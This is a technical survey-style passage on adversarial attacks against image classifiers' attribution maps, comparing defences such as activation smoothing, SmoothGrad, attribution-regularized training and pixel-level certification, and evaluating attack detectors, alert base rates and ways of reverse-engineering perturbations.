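If curvature lets an attacker change an attribution map, lowering the curvature should make the map more stable, so each repair also tests whether curvature is the cause. A more stable map isn't enough to confirm this, because the repair may have worked for some other reason or the map may no longer describe the network.

### Rounding the corners

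Dombrowski and colleagues propose applying the attribution method to a copy of the network in which softplus functions with a small β replace the relus. The original relu network stays unchanged and still provides the label. They found that a β of around 1 works well.

In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), the step from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00) shifts all of the importance from the first input to the second without smoothing, but only half a percent of it with smoothing at β = 1. A rank-based measure would not show this improvement because the step still changes which input is more important, so the top-1 intersection is zero with or without smoothing.

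Dombrowski and colleagues tested the repair on pictures they had already perturbed so that their maps copied a target map. As they lowered β and recomputed the maps, the maps became less like the target and more like the original for all six attribution methods. This is good evidence for the curvature explanation, because the only change was how sharply the network's activation functions bend. It is weaker evidence that smoothing works as a defence, because the attacker built the perturbations against sharp-cornered networks and hadn't taken the smoothing into account.

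The researchers attacked the smoothed maps directly, using 100 pairs of pictures and a β of 0.8. The attack still changed the smoothed maps, but they ended up further from the target than unsmoothed maps did, even though the perturbations were about as large or slightly more visible.

Some of this advantage may come from a weaker attack. The search ran for 1,500 steps against five of the six original methods, but against only one of the smoothed versions. The other smoothed versions got 500 steps or fewer. But fewer steps may have been enough, since a smooth function is easier to search, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the picture, resisted about as well when the search ran for 1,500 steps.

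### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad steadies the map in the min example for a similar reason. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each input at (1.00, 1.01), the first input is the smaller one in about 53% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is (0.53, 0.47). At (1.01, 1.00) it is (0.47, 0.53). The noisy copies fall on both sides of the kink, so the average barely depends on which side the original point was on.

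Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two repairs are equivalent for a network with one layer, $g(x)=\mathrm{relu}(w^\top x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla g(x-\eta)\big]=\nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $g_\beta$ is the softplus version of the network. The noise must follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, close to normal, that narrows as β grows. A relu's slope is either zero or one, so its average slope over noisy copies is the share of copies that switch the neuron on. With this noise, that share follows the same S-shaped curve as the slope of a softplus as the neuron's weighted sum rises.

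The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, where noise in the image reaches later layers in a distorted form. For those networks, the researchers only observe that the two methods give similar-looking maps. Smoothing the corners needs one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

### What a smoothed map describes

A smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that chose the label. The gradient of min(x₁, x₂) at (0.2, 0.9) is (1, 0), which is exactly right for small changes, since x₂ could fall to 0.2 without affecting the output. With β = 1, the smoothed gradient is about (0.67, 0.33), so a third of the importance goes to x₂ even though small changes to it have no effect. Larger decreases in x₂ do affect the output, so whether smoothing makes a map less faithful depends on the size of change the user cares about.

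In a trained network, the two functions can differ substantially. On DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the usual starting value of β = 10 gave maps that no longer resembled those of the relu network, and they had to run their attack with values from 30 to 300. For defence they recommend a much lower β, around 1. A steady map of the smoothed DenseNet could therefore differ a good deal from the map of the network people use.

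Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, consider the protection from softplus and SmoothGrad partial. (They also call the two methods identical, which is more than the one-layer theorem supports.) Their alternative learns a map $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It multiplies several noisy copies $x_i$ of the picture by this map and looks for the $m$ that minimises

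$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_c(m\odot x_i)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

where $n$ is the number of copies. The first term favours a mask that keeps the probability of class $c$ high in every copy, and the second favours a small mask. Lim and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how far the picture can move before the masked picture loses its class. The bound is larger for a smaller mask, but it also shrinks if the mask hides too much of the evidence for the class, so steadiness and accuracy pull in opposite directions.

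They count it as a strength that their maps recover the original class of pictures that a class attack has altered. For an explanation, this is only partly a strength. If the network now labels a monkey picture "fish", a mask chosen to bring out "monkey" can stay perfectly steady, but it doesn't explain the "fish" label.

### Training the network for steady maps

Changing the network itself avoids the mismatch between map and network. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, add a penalty to the training loss $\ell$. They apply integrated gradients to the loss along the line from a picture $x$ to a perturbed version $x'$, which gives each pixel a contribution $J_i$ to the change in the loss. Training then minimises

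$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\sum_i|J_i(x,x')|\qquad\text{where}\qquad \sum_i J_i(x,x')=\ell(x')-\ell(x)$$

Chen and colleagues show that without the absolute values, and with λ = 1, the formula is ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from the attacked pictures that raise its loss most. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the two changes cancel in adversarial training but add up to a penalty of 6. In a second version, they add the penalty to adversarial training instead of to the ordinary loss.

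They tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on integrated gradients. The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training and the second version of the penalty. "Overlap" is the top-k intersection after the attack, with k = 1,000 for the flower pictures and 100 for the rest. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic sign images.

| Pictures | Ordinary: clean accuracy | Ordinary: overlap | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: overlap | With penalty: clean accuracy | With penalty: overlap |
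|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 46.6% | 98.4% | 62.6% | 98.3% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 39.0% | 85.7% | 46.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% | 54.2% | 97.6% | 68.9% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 8.1% | 83.8% | 55.9% | 82.4% | 66.3% |

The penalty made the attribution maps more stable on every dataset. On the flower images, most of the gain came from adversarial training alone, although it is meant only to protect the label. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the gain came from the penalty. The Fashion-MNIST gain is harder to interpret because Kamath and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary networks trained on that dataset mostly move the top pixels by a single position.

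Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on clean pictures, 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points, very small, but the error rate doubles on MNIST and triples on the traffic signs, from 1.4% to 4.3%. The comparison of maps uses only pictures that each network classifies correctly, so a less accurate network may be tested on a slightly easier set.

The training also didn't fully minimize the attribution term. On MNIST, with the first version of the penalty, that term was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss had fallen to about 1. Chen and colleagues report that training became very unstable in deeper networks, possibly because the penalty requires second derivatives.

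### Holding one map still or several

Boopathy and colleagues train networks to keep the maps of the wrong classes still as well. The motive is their Proposition 1, since a class attack can't succeed if the two maps can't change by the minimum it requires. A defender doesn't know which class the attacker will choose, so they weight each wrong class by its probability on the perturbed picture:

$$\tilde D(x,x')=\frac12\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\frac12\sum_{j\neq y}p_j(x')\,\|I(x,j)-I(x',j)\|_1$$

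During training, the perturbed picture $x'$ is the one that changes the class activation maps most (in a version called Int) or the one that raises the classification loss most (Int2). The network otherwise learns from clean pictures. A third version, used for comparison, penalises only changes in the true class's map.

The table covers a small network on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, and a larger network on a reduced version of ImageNet, with a budget of 8 out of 255. The last column is the rank correlation between the true class's maps before and after a map attack.

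| Pictures | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under class attack | Rank correlation under map attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | −0.09 |
| | Adversarial | 98.0% | 89.0% | 0.86 |
| | True class's map only | 97.5% | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| | Int | 95.0% | 79.0% | 0.91 |
| | Int2 | 95.0% | 84.5% | 0.92 |
| Reduced ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.0% | 4.0% | 0.67 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 7.0% | 0.88 |
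| | Int | 66.0% | 28.0% | 0.95 |
| | Int2 | 65.5% | 26.5% | 0.95 |

The row for the true class's map is the most informative about where evidence goes. The network in that row has far steadier maps than the ordinary network, yet class attacks still fool it on seven pictures out of eight. This is possible because the fish logit can rise even while the monkey map stays steady. The gap is similar on CIFAR-10, where the version with one map has 6.5% accuracy under attack and Int has 27%.

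Clean accuracy falls most on the reduced ImageNet, where Int and Int2 lower it by about 11 points. On CIFAR-10, Int scored 73.5% and ordinary training 76.5%, but each figure comes from only 200 test pictures, too few to establish a difference that small. Each pass through the data took at least four times as long with the method by Chen and colleagues as with Int. Boopathy and colleagues left Chen's method out of the tests on their larger network because integrated gradients would have required too much computation.

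### Whether lower curvature is the reason

These training results fit the curvature explanation but don't isolate it, because the penalty in *Robust Attribution Regularization* also applies to steep gradients whose direction never changes. Chen and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, their objective is the same as adversarial training. No perturbation can rearrange the scaled map of such a network, but the penalty is still above zero.

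Mehrpanah and colleagues come closer to testing the cause. They trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on a small subset of ImageNet and compared several ways of lowering curvature. Penalising curvature directly gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long to train. A large learning rate, which their theory says lowers curvature as a side effect, also gave steadier gradient maps, with competitive accuracy and almost no extra computation. It is reassuring that such different methods all steady the maps, though the learning rate affects much more in a network than its curvature.

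A large learning rate often failed to make attention maps more stable, as the researchers had predicted from their entropy argument. To test that explanation, they replaced the softmax in the attention layers with a kernel-based version whose weights don't have to add up to one. With this change, a large learning rate stabilized the attention maps too. They don't present the replacement as a finished remedy.

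Smoothing the corners of the activation function may also add little for transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that its benefit is unclear for networks that already use GELU. At its sharpest point, GELU bends about as much as a softplus with β = 3.2, which is much closer to the recommended β of 1 than to a relu. Yet in experiments by Pesce and colleagues, the maps of ViT-B16 moved further than those of ResNet-18, which uses relus. Attention layers multiply activations together, which probably adds curvature.

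Retrained networks often have maps that look better as well as steadier, which can be misleading. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. They measured the alignment between each picture and its gradient map, which is the absolute value of their inner product divided by the length of the gradient. Networks that were more resistant to class attacks had higher median alignment, though the effect levelled off on MNIST.

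Alignment, measured by the inner product of an image and its attribution map, shouldn't be equated with interpretability. In a picture of a digit, the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to the inner product even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. A map that resembles the picture is easier to believe, but the resemblance doesn't make it a more accurate account of the network. A retrained network's map also can't explain decisions the old network already made, because the two networks have different weights.

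### Guarantees for single pixels

All these repairs were tested against particular attacks, and a better attack might defeat them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a stated size. Earlier certificates for attribution maps covered a single number for the whole map, such as the smallest possible top-k intersection. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify individual pixels.

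Their method first reduces a map to two values, 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the rest. It then adds random noise to the picture 100 times and computes the reduced map each time. If a pixel is in the top K% with a probability above a threshold τ, the method certifies it as important. If it is outside the top K% with a probability above τ, the method certifies it as unimportant. Otherwise it abstains. A certified pixel keeps its status under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

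$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius $R$ is 0.10. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

In the min example, the top 50% of the gradient map is the more important of the two inputs. At (1.00, 1.01), the first input ranks higher in about 52% of the noisy copies, so the method abstains. At (0.2, 0.9), it ranks higher in more than 99.9% of them, so the method certifies it as important. With enough samples, the method certifies exactly the points more than 0.10 away from the kink.

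Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. They used 100 pictures that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. For maps computed at the input pixels, the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, had the most, and layer-wise relevance propagation came second. Most methods did better when they computed the maps on the network's last grid of features and enlarged them.

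An abstention doesn't prove that an attacker could change the pixel's attribution. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, or 38 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, far more than the attacks in earlier sections add to a colour value. Gradient maps change a lot under much weaker noise, so it is unsurprising that few of their pixels are certified.

The guarantee covers only perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.10. Changing all 150,528 colour values by 8 out of 255 gives a length of about 12, or 120 times the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over the picture would change each value by less than a tenth of one step, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. The guarantee is more useful against perturbations of a few pixels, since a single colour value could change by about 25 steps and stay within the radius.

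A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold, and both reduce the number of certified pixels. At τ = 0.95, no method certified any pixels, because 100 samples are too few. Even if all 100 noisy copies agree on a pixel, there is a 0.6% chance that this would happen with a true probability of only 0.95, and the method allows an error of 0.1%. Certification also takes more computing time. RISE needs 6,000 masked pictures for a single map and therefore 600,000 for a certified one.

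The certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies, so the ordinary map of the same picture can still move. Like rank correlation, it does not measure the size of the scores, so every certificate would still hold if all the scores in the monkey map fell by a third.

A high share of certified pixels can also come from a useless map. If a method picked its top 5% of pixels at random in each noisy copy, each pixel would have a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5%, so with enough samples every pixel would be certified as unimportant. Anani and colleagues found a case of uninformative stability in practice. On the last feature grid of the convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certified shares because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every picture.

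They therefore added two tests of whether certified pixels matter. The first puts four pictures of different classes in a two by two grid and measures how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lie in that class's picture. On this test, the gradient and guided backpropagation did no better than chance at the last feature grid. The second test deletes the pixels certified as important, starting with the most important, and measures how far the network's confidence in the true class falls. For input-level maps, confidence fell most steeply with relevance propagation and RISE, the two methods with the most certified pixels.

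The deletion test was less reliable for maps from the last feature grid. Deleting the grid patterns in the gradient and guided backpropagation maps also made confidence fall steeply, even though those patterns didn't point to the right picture. Anani and colleagues suggest that the deletions themselves disrupt the network by leaving regular holes across the picture.

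## Attribution shifts as evidence of an attack and of its purpose

If attacks change attribution maps, an unusual map might be a sign that somebody has tampered with the picture. Several groups have built detectors on this idea. A detector measures some property of a picture and raises an alert if the result looks abnormal. Its detection rate is the share of attacked pictures that cause an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean pictures that do. A stricter threshold for alerts lowers both, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Many papers also report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

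### Detectors that use attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use leave-one-out attribution, which sets one colour value at a time to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$I_i(x)=p_c(x)-p_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the picture with value $i$ set to zero. The researchers noticed that these scores are more spread out for attacked pictures than for clean ones. They measure the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the scores. The detector can compute this from the picture itself, without a clean copy.

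They conjecture that attacks push pictures into an unstable region near a class boundary. A simpler explanation may be that the scores are changes in probability, which are larger near the boundary. Suppose there are two classes and blanking a pixel lowers the logit margin by 0.1. At a margin of 9.2, the predicted class's probability falls from 0.9999 by about 0.00001. At a margin of zero, it falls from 0.5 to 0.475, over 2,000 times as much. An attack that stops just past the boundary leaves a small margin, which enlarges every score. The detector may therefore partly measure how close the decision was, and clean pictures can be ambiguous too. This fits their finding that the spread of the scores stops working as a signal when the network gives the wrong label with high confidence.

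To catch those cases, they also compute attributions for neurons in the middle layers and combine all the spreads with a logistic regression. They tested this version on three datasets and six attacks. For each attack, they made 2,000 perturbed pictures from correctly classified test pictures. They fit the detector on half of these, with their clean originals, and tested it on the other half. The table gives the results for the C&W and PGD attacks.

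| Pictures and network | C&W: AUC | C&W: detected at 1% false alarms | C&W: at 5% | C&W: at 10% | PGD: at 1% | PGD: at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% | 21% | 75% |

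Across these rows, the AUC falls only from 1.000 to 0.958, while the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 98% to 7%. For C&W attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the attribution detector had a higher AUC than a rival detector that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on the training pictures, but it caught fewer attacks at 1% false alarms (33%, against 48%). Computing the scores also takes one run through the network for each colour value, which means 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

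The detector by Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, attributes the output to neurons instead of pixels. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they compute a SHAP value for every class. These values form the picture's signature, which has 640 numbers on CIFAR-10 (64 neurons times 10 classes). A second neural network learns to separate the signatures of clean and attacked pictures, with an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The results were almost the same (0.965 and 0.973) when they tested it on a type of attack left out of the training. They report high detection rates for most attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

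The test may be easier than it looks because the researchers seem to have kept only clean pictures that the classifier got right. The CIFAR-10 part of the test has 9,339 clean pictures, which matches the classifier's 93.39% accuracy on the 10,000 pictures in the standard CIFAR-10 test set. If they left out the misclassified pictures, the false-alarm rate doesn't cover the clean pictures most likely to have odd attributions.

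A third detector, AmI, published in 2018, works on face recognition. It finds neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, weakens the other neurons, and raises an alert if the label changes. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce its results. With one setting at its default of 60, AmI detected 19% and 40% of two kinds of attack that add a patch to the picture, compared with the 97% and 98% originally reported. They matched the original figures only by retuning the setting to values between 8 and 19, depending on the attack. A defender can't tune a detector this way, because they don't know which attack to expect. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library, though Ma and Ye illustrate this with only a handful of pictures.

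Ma and Ye also criticise the original evaluation for testing only on attacked pictures, which would leave out false alarms. However, the abstract of the 2018 paper reports a false-alarm rate of 9.91% on clean pictures.

### Pictures whose label had not changed

Most tests of these detectors use class attacks that succeeded. Fidel and colleagues kept only attacked pictures that reached the target label. Yang, Chen and colleagues used attacks designed to change the label. Neither evaluation appears to include map attacks, or class attacks that stopped before the label changed.

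Ma and Ye's experiment comes closest to such a test, though largely unintentionally. They ran the C&W attack on pictures of faces, and most of the resulting pictures kept their correct label. The table shows how many AmI flagged at two values of AmI's setting. The row totals differ because Ma and Ye count fewer pictures at the default setting.

| Value of the setting | Flagged, among pictures with a changed label | Flagged, among pictures with the correct label |
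|---|---|---|
| 60 (default) | 10 of 13 | 10 of 4,251 |
| 5 | 1,320 of 1,320 | 4,948 of 5,385 |

At a setting of 5, the detector caught every successful attack and also flagged 92% of the pictures that kept their label. Ma and Ye class alerts on correctly labelled pictures as false alarms. But these pictures had apparently been attacked too, so the alerts could also count as correct detections of failed attacks. Running the detector on untouched faces would show which interpretation is right. If it flags 92% of those too, it is reacting to faces in general and not to perturbations.

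A detector that uses only the spread of the scores could also miss a map attack. In version A of the four-pixel image, the monkey map is reversed but contains the same scores, so the interquartile range doesn't change. A real map attack wouldn't just reorder the scores, and the multi-layer version of the detector might detect changes inside the network. Still, the high detection rates for class attacks aren't evidence that the detector would detect a map attack.

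### Detectors that ignore attributions

Detecting an attack may not require attributions. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each picture by 51 numbers computed from its pixels alone. Nine measure frequencies (how much of the picture consists of fine detail), 39 measure how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, two measure edges and texture, and one measures how far the picture lies from a reference set of normal pictures. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the picture has been attacked, without using the network under attack, its label or its attribution map.

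The researchers tested it on FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks and on DAmageNet, a dataset of attacked ImageNet pictures. When trained and tested on the same attack, the best version, which uses decision trees, was right on 99.5% to 99.85% of pictures. When the attacks differed, its accuracy averaged about 95%. The lowest accuracy for any version was 86.17%, for a small neural network trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet.

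These figures are at least as good as those of the attribution detectors, but the datasets, networks and measures differ, so the comparison doesn't establish which approach is better. Half of the test pictures were attacked and half were clean, and the main results give accuracy without a separate false-alarm rate. They also leave out clean pictures with ordinary noise or compression, which alter fine detail as well.

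The paper also offers a proof that a linear boundary in feature space can separate attacked images from clean ones. The proof constructs a boundary only between one image and its own perturbed copy, and a different image could need a different boundary. The evidence that one detector works for many images therefore comes from the experiments.

Because the 51 numbers don't depend on the label, this detector should respond to a perturbation the same way whether or not the label changes. That would help it detect map attacks and unfinished class attacks, but the reported tests don't separate pictures by whether their label changed, so this is an inference. Smaller perturbations may also be harder to detect. On pictures perturbed to make vision-language models break their rules, detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a budget of 16 out of 255 to 98.2% with no limit. Many map attacks use a budget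 of 8 out of 255 or less. A detector that uses only pixels also can't identify which class, if any, the perturbation favours.

Another approach is to change a picture slightly and check whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, apply six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and score each picture by how often its label stays the same and how little the confidence moves. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this score separated clean pictures from pictures under a PGD attack with an AUC of 0.83, at a budget of only 2 out of 255. The network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.37, and a value below 0.5 means that attacked pictures tended to get higher confidence than clean ones.

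On clean data, however, the same score was worse than confidence at finding ordinary mistakes. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. A change to the picture can flip the label only if

$$f_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}f_j(x)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $\Delta$ is the list of changes in all the logits. Whether a label survives therefore depends heavily on the gap between the two highest logits, which the network's output already reveals. Stability adds information mainly when something has distorted that output, as an attack does. The same probably applies to the spread of leave-one-out scores, which also depends on that gap.

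### Attackers who know the detector

A detection rate measured on standard attacks describes attackers who don't know that the detector exists. Many different perturbations give an image the same wrong label, and an attacker who knows about the detector can search for any that it misses. A detector that catches 99% of standard perturbations could therefore catch almost none of the ones it would face in practice. Claims about a detector need to be tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how it works and tries to evade it.

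Kalita and Singh point out that detectors that looked effective on standard attacks have often failed once the attacker knew about them. Their own score could also be evaded, though the attack then changed the label much less often. Fidel and colleagues leave an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the detector, to future work. They note that it would be hard to build because the computation of SHAP values isn't differentiable, but that difficulty doesn't show that the detector would withstand an adaptive attack. The main experiments in *FeatureLens* don't include an adaptive attacker either.

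Boopathy and colleagues ran the closest thing to an adaptive test for changes in the maps themselves. They looked for perturbations that change the label from monkey to fish while changing the maps as little as possible, and compared several ways of measuring the change in the maps. Earlier researchers had reported that hiding the change in the map is not much harder than changing the label alone, but they had checked the map of only one class.

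Boopathy and colleagues found the same when they checked only the monkey map. An attack could keep the change in that map small, but the fish map then changed more than under an ordinary PGD attack, as measured by the rank correlation between the fish maps before and after. When they summed the absolute changes in both maps, the discrepancy stayed high, and a larger budget barely reduced it. They illustrate this mainly with the single monkey picture and give further results in an appendix.

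Their Proposition 1 explains the result. It sets a minimum total change across the two maps (6 for logits of 10 and 4), but that change can fall on either one. If someone checks only the monkey map, the attacker can put all 6 units into the fish map.

Checking every class was also less effective than checking the two that matter, probably because the measure averages over all the classes it includes. A forced change of 6 gives an average of at least 3 over two classes, but only 0.006 over a thousand. Measuring the change by Euclidean length was less effective too. The attacker can spread a change of 6 evenly over the 196 cells of a 14 by 14 grid, which gives it a Euclidean length of only 0.43.

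So a detector based on the two-class discrepancy would be hard to evade, but defenders usually can't run it. It requires comparing a picture with its clean original, and a deployed system, such as a hospital scanner or an online service, usually receives only one version. The defender also doesn't know the attacker's target class. An attack that changes only the attribution map and leaves the margin alone need not produce any discrepancy.

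### How many alerts would be real

Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate screens 1,000,000 pictures, 100 of which attackers have perturbed. It flags 95 of the perturbed pictures and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alerts are for perturbed pictures.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of pictures are attacked, $d$ is the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

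$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\,a}$$

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% adds five real alerts to the 95. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean picture in 10,500. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested each attack with 1,000 clean pictures, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.1%, about ten times the rate required, and the test is too small to show whether a detector is good enough for this setting.

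Two published results show how much the assumed rates matter. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the attribution detector caught 7% of C&W attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, so 7 of its 10,006 alerts would be real. *FeatureLens* was right on 99.7% of pictures in its C&W test. If its errors fell equally on clean and attacked pictures, its false-alarm rate would be 0.3%, and about 3% of its alerts would be real.

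The example assumes that attacks are rare. If attackers had perturbed one picture in a hundred, the same detector would produce 9,500 real alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 49% would be real. A detector can therefore be useful where there is reason to expect attacks, or as a quick first filter before a more careful check. Without such a reason, an alert alone is weak evidence against the person who submitted the picture.

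### What each cause should look like

Suppose an investigator does have the clean original, and the two versions get the same label but different attribution maps. The table compares three possible causes of the difference. An unfinished class attack is an attempt to change the label that stopped early or failed. "Tested" means that experiments have measured the effect, and "inference" means that it follows from the mathematics or from related experiments.

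| Cause | Logits | Map of the predicted class | Map of the rival class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map attack | Nearly constant if the attacker holds the outputs fixed (tested). May drift if the attacker preserves only the label (inference). | Importance moves far, sometimes into a shape the attacker chose (tested). | Its total stays the same if its logit does (inference, for complete maps). Its pattern may move too (inference). |
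| Unfinished class attack | The margin over one class falls toward zero (inference, since tests cover mainly attacks that changed the label). | May fade, move or hardly change (inference). | Its total usually rises, but need not if the true class's logit falls instead (inference, for complete maps). |
| Ordinary noise or compression | Small changes that favour no chosen class (inference), occasionally large enough to change a label (tested). | Fine detail scatters but the overall shape mostly survives (tested for noise, inference for compression). | Similar scatter, with no steady gain for one class (inference). |

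Ordinary processing, a map attack and a class attack can all greatly change the map of the predicted class, so that map, which is the one users usually see, is the least useful for telling them apart. The logits are the most useful evidence. Suppose the logits for monkey and fish start at 10 and 4. If they stay there while the monkey map changes completely, noise is unlikely and a map attack is a good candidate. If they move to 8.5 and 7.5, something has added evidence for fish relative to monkey, and a class attack is more plausible. If they move to 9.8 and 4.3, ordinary processing could easily explain the change.

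Ordinary processing can have larger effects. Kalita and Singh measured how often each of their mild changes flips the label on four networks with a retrained last layer. JPEG compression at quality 75 changed 21.7% of labels on CIFAR-10, 5.1% on STL-10 (larger photographs of similar objects) and 3.2% on photographs of landscapes and buildings. Faint random noise changed 6.1%, 1.8% and 2.0%. On small retinal scans, however, noise changed 21.9% of labels and compression 2.3%. Low resolution probably explains some of the fragility of CIFAR-10 pictures, so a change in the logits that would be suspicious for a large photograph could be normal for a thumbnail. An investigator needs to know what the same processing does to other pictures from the same source.

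Logits are much less useful without the clean original, because even an untouched photograph of a monkey holding a fish might give logits of 8.5 for monkey and 7.5 for fish. An investigator could partly make up for this by compressing or blurring the picture slightly and recording all the logits after each change. If the fish logit collapses while the monkey logit recovers, an attacker probably added the evidence for fish. This is an inference from Kalita and Singh's results, since they record the label and the highest probability rather than the logits of a suspected target. The investigator would also need to run the test on clean pictures of monkeys with fish, because their fish logits might be fragile as well.

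A gain for a rival class also doesn't prove that the attacker chose that class. Many attacks on the label aim for any wrong class, and they tend to push the image toward one the network already ranked highly. eXIAA blends in features of the runner-up class, but it does so to change the attribution map while keeping the label. So if the runner-up gains, the attacker may have wanted that class, any wrong class, or only a different map. A gain for a class far down the original ranking is better evidence of a deliberate choice. If the network originally ranked "fish" 600th for a picture of a monkey, an attack aimed at any wrong label would be unlikely to end at "fish".

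### Recovering the perturbation from the attacked picture

An investigator who could subtract the perturbation would not need the missing clean copy. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) try to estimate both the perturbation and the original picture from the attacked picture alone.

Gong and colleagues explain that a denoiser, a network that learns to remove small disturbances from pictures, may not recover the part of a perturbation that affects the classifier. A denoiser learns only to make its output close to the original pixel by pixel. A denoised monkey picture could differ from the original by a tiny amount per pixel and still get the label "fish". The difference between the attacked and denoised pictures, which should be the perturbation, would then contain no evidence for "fish". Their method, class-discriminative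 denoising, therefore combines denoising with a requirement to preserve the perturbation's effects on the predicted class.

In principle, this would reveal an attacker's aim, since one could compare the logits of the recovered original and the attacked picture to see which class gained. The approach is best suited to attacks that change the label, because that change helps to identify the perturbation. If an attack targets only the attribution map, or pushes the picture toward another class without yet changing the label, the original and perturbed pictures have the same label, so requiring the right labels would constrain the solution much less. A version for these attacks would probably have to match the logits or the maps instead.

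A more modest goal is to identify the method that produced the perturbation. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports that a classifier could recognise the attack algorithm and the perturbation budget from the true perturbation, but not from the attacked picture alone unless the perturbation was large. The researchers also tried estimating the perturbation from the attacked picture first. They did not test whether an attacker could disguise the method. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has a research programme on the topic called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) cites the programme alongside several papers on tracing attacks to their methods.

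An investigator who identifies the attack algorithm learns a little about the attacker's purpose. An algorithm designed to change attribution maps would suggest that the attacker wanted to mislead the people who read them. PGD can be used to cause either a chosen misclassification or any misclassification, so recognising it does not reveal whether the attacker was aiming for a particular class.

A bright region in an attribution map is weak evidence that an attacker changed that region. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) tested this link on image and malware classifiers by comparing the features an attack had changed with the features that explanation methods such as SHAP credited for the wrong prediction. On average, 45% of the attacked samples for each model showed only a weak match, and 36% of the changed features worked against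 the attack by supporting the original label. These averages mix images with malware, whose features are quite different from pixels.

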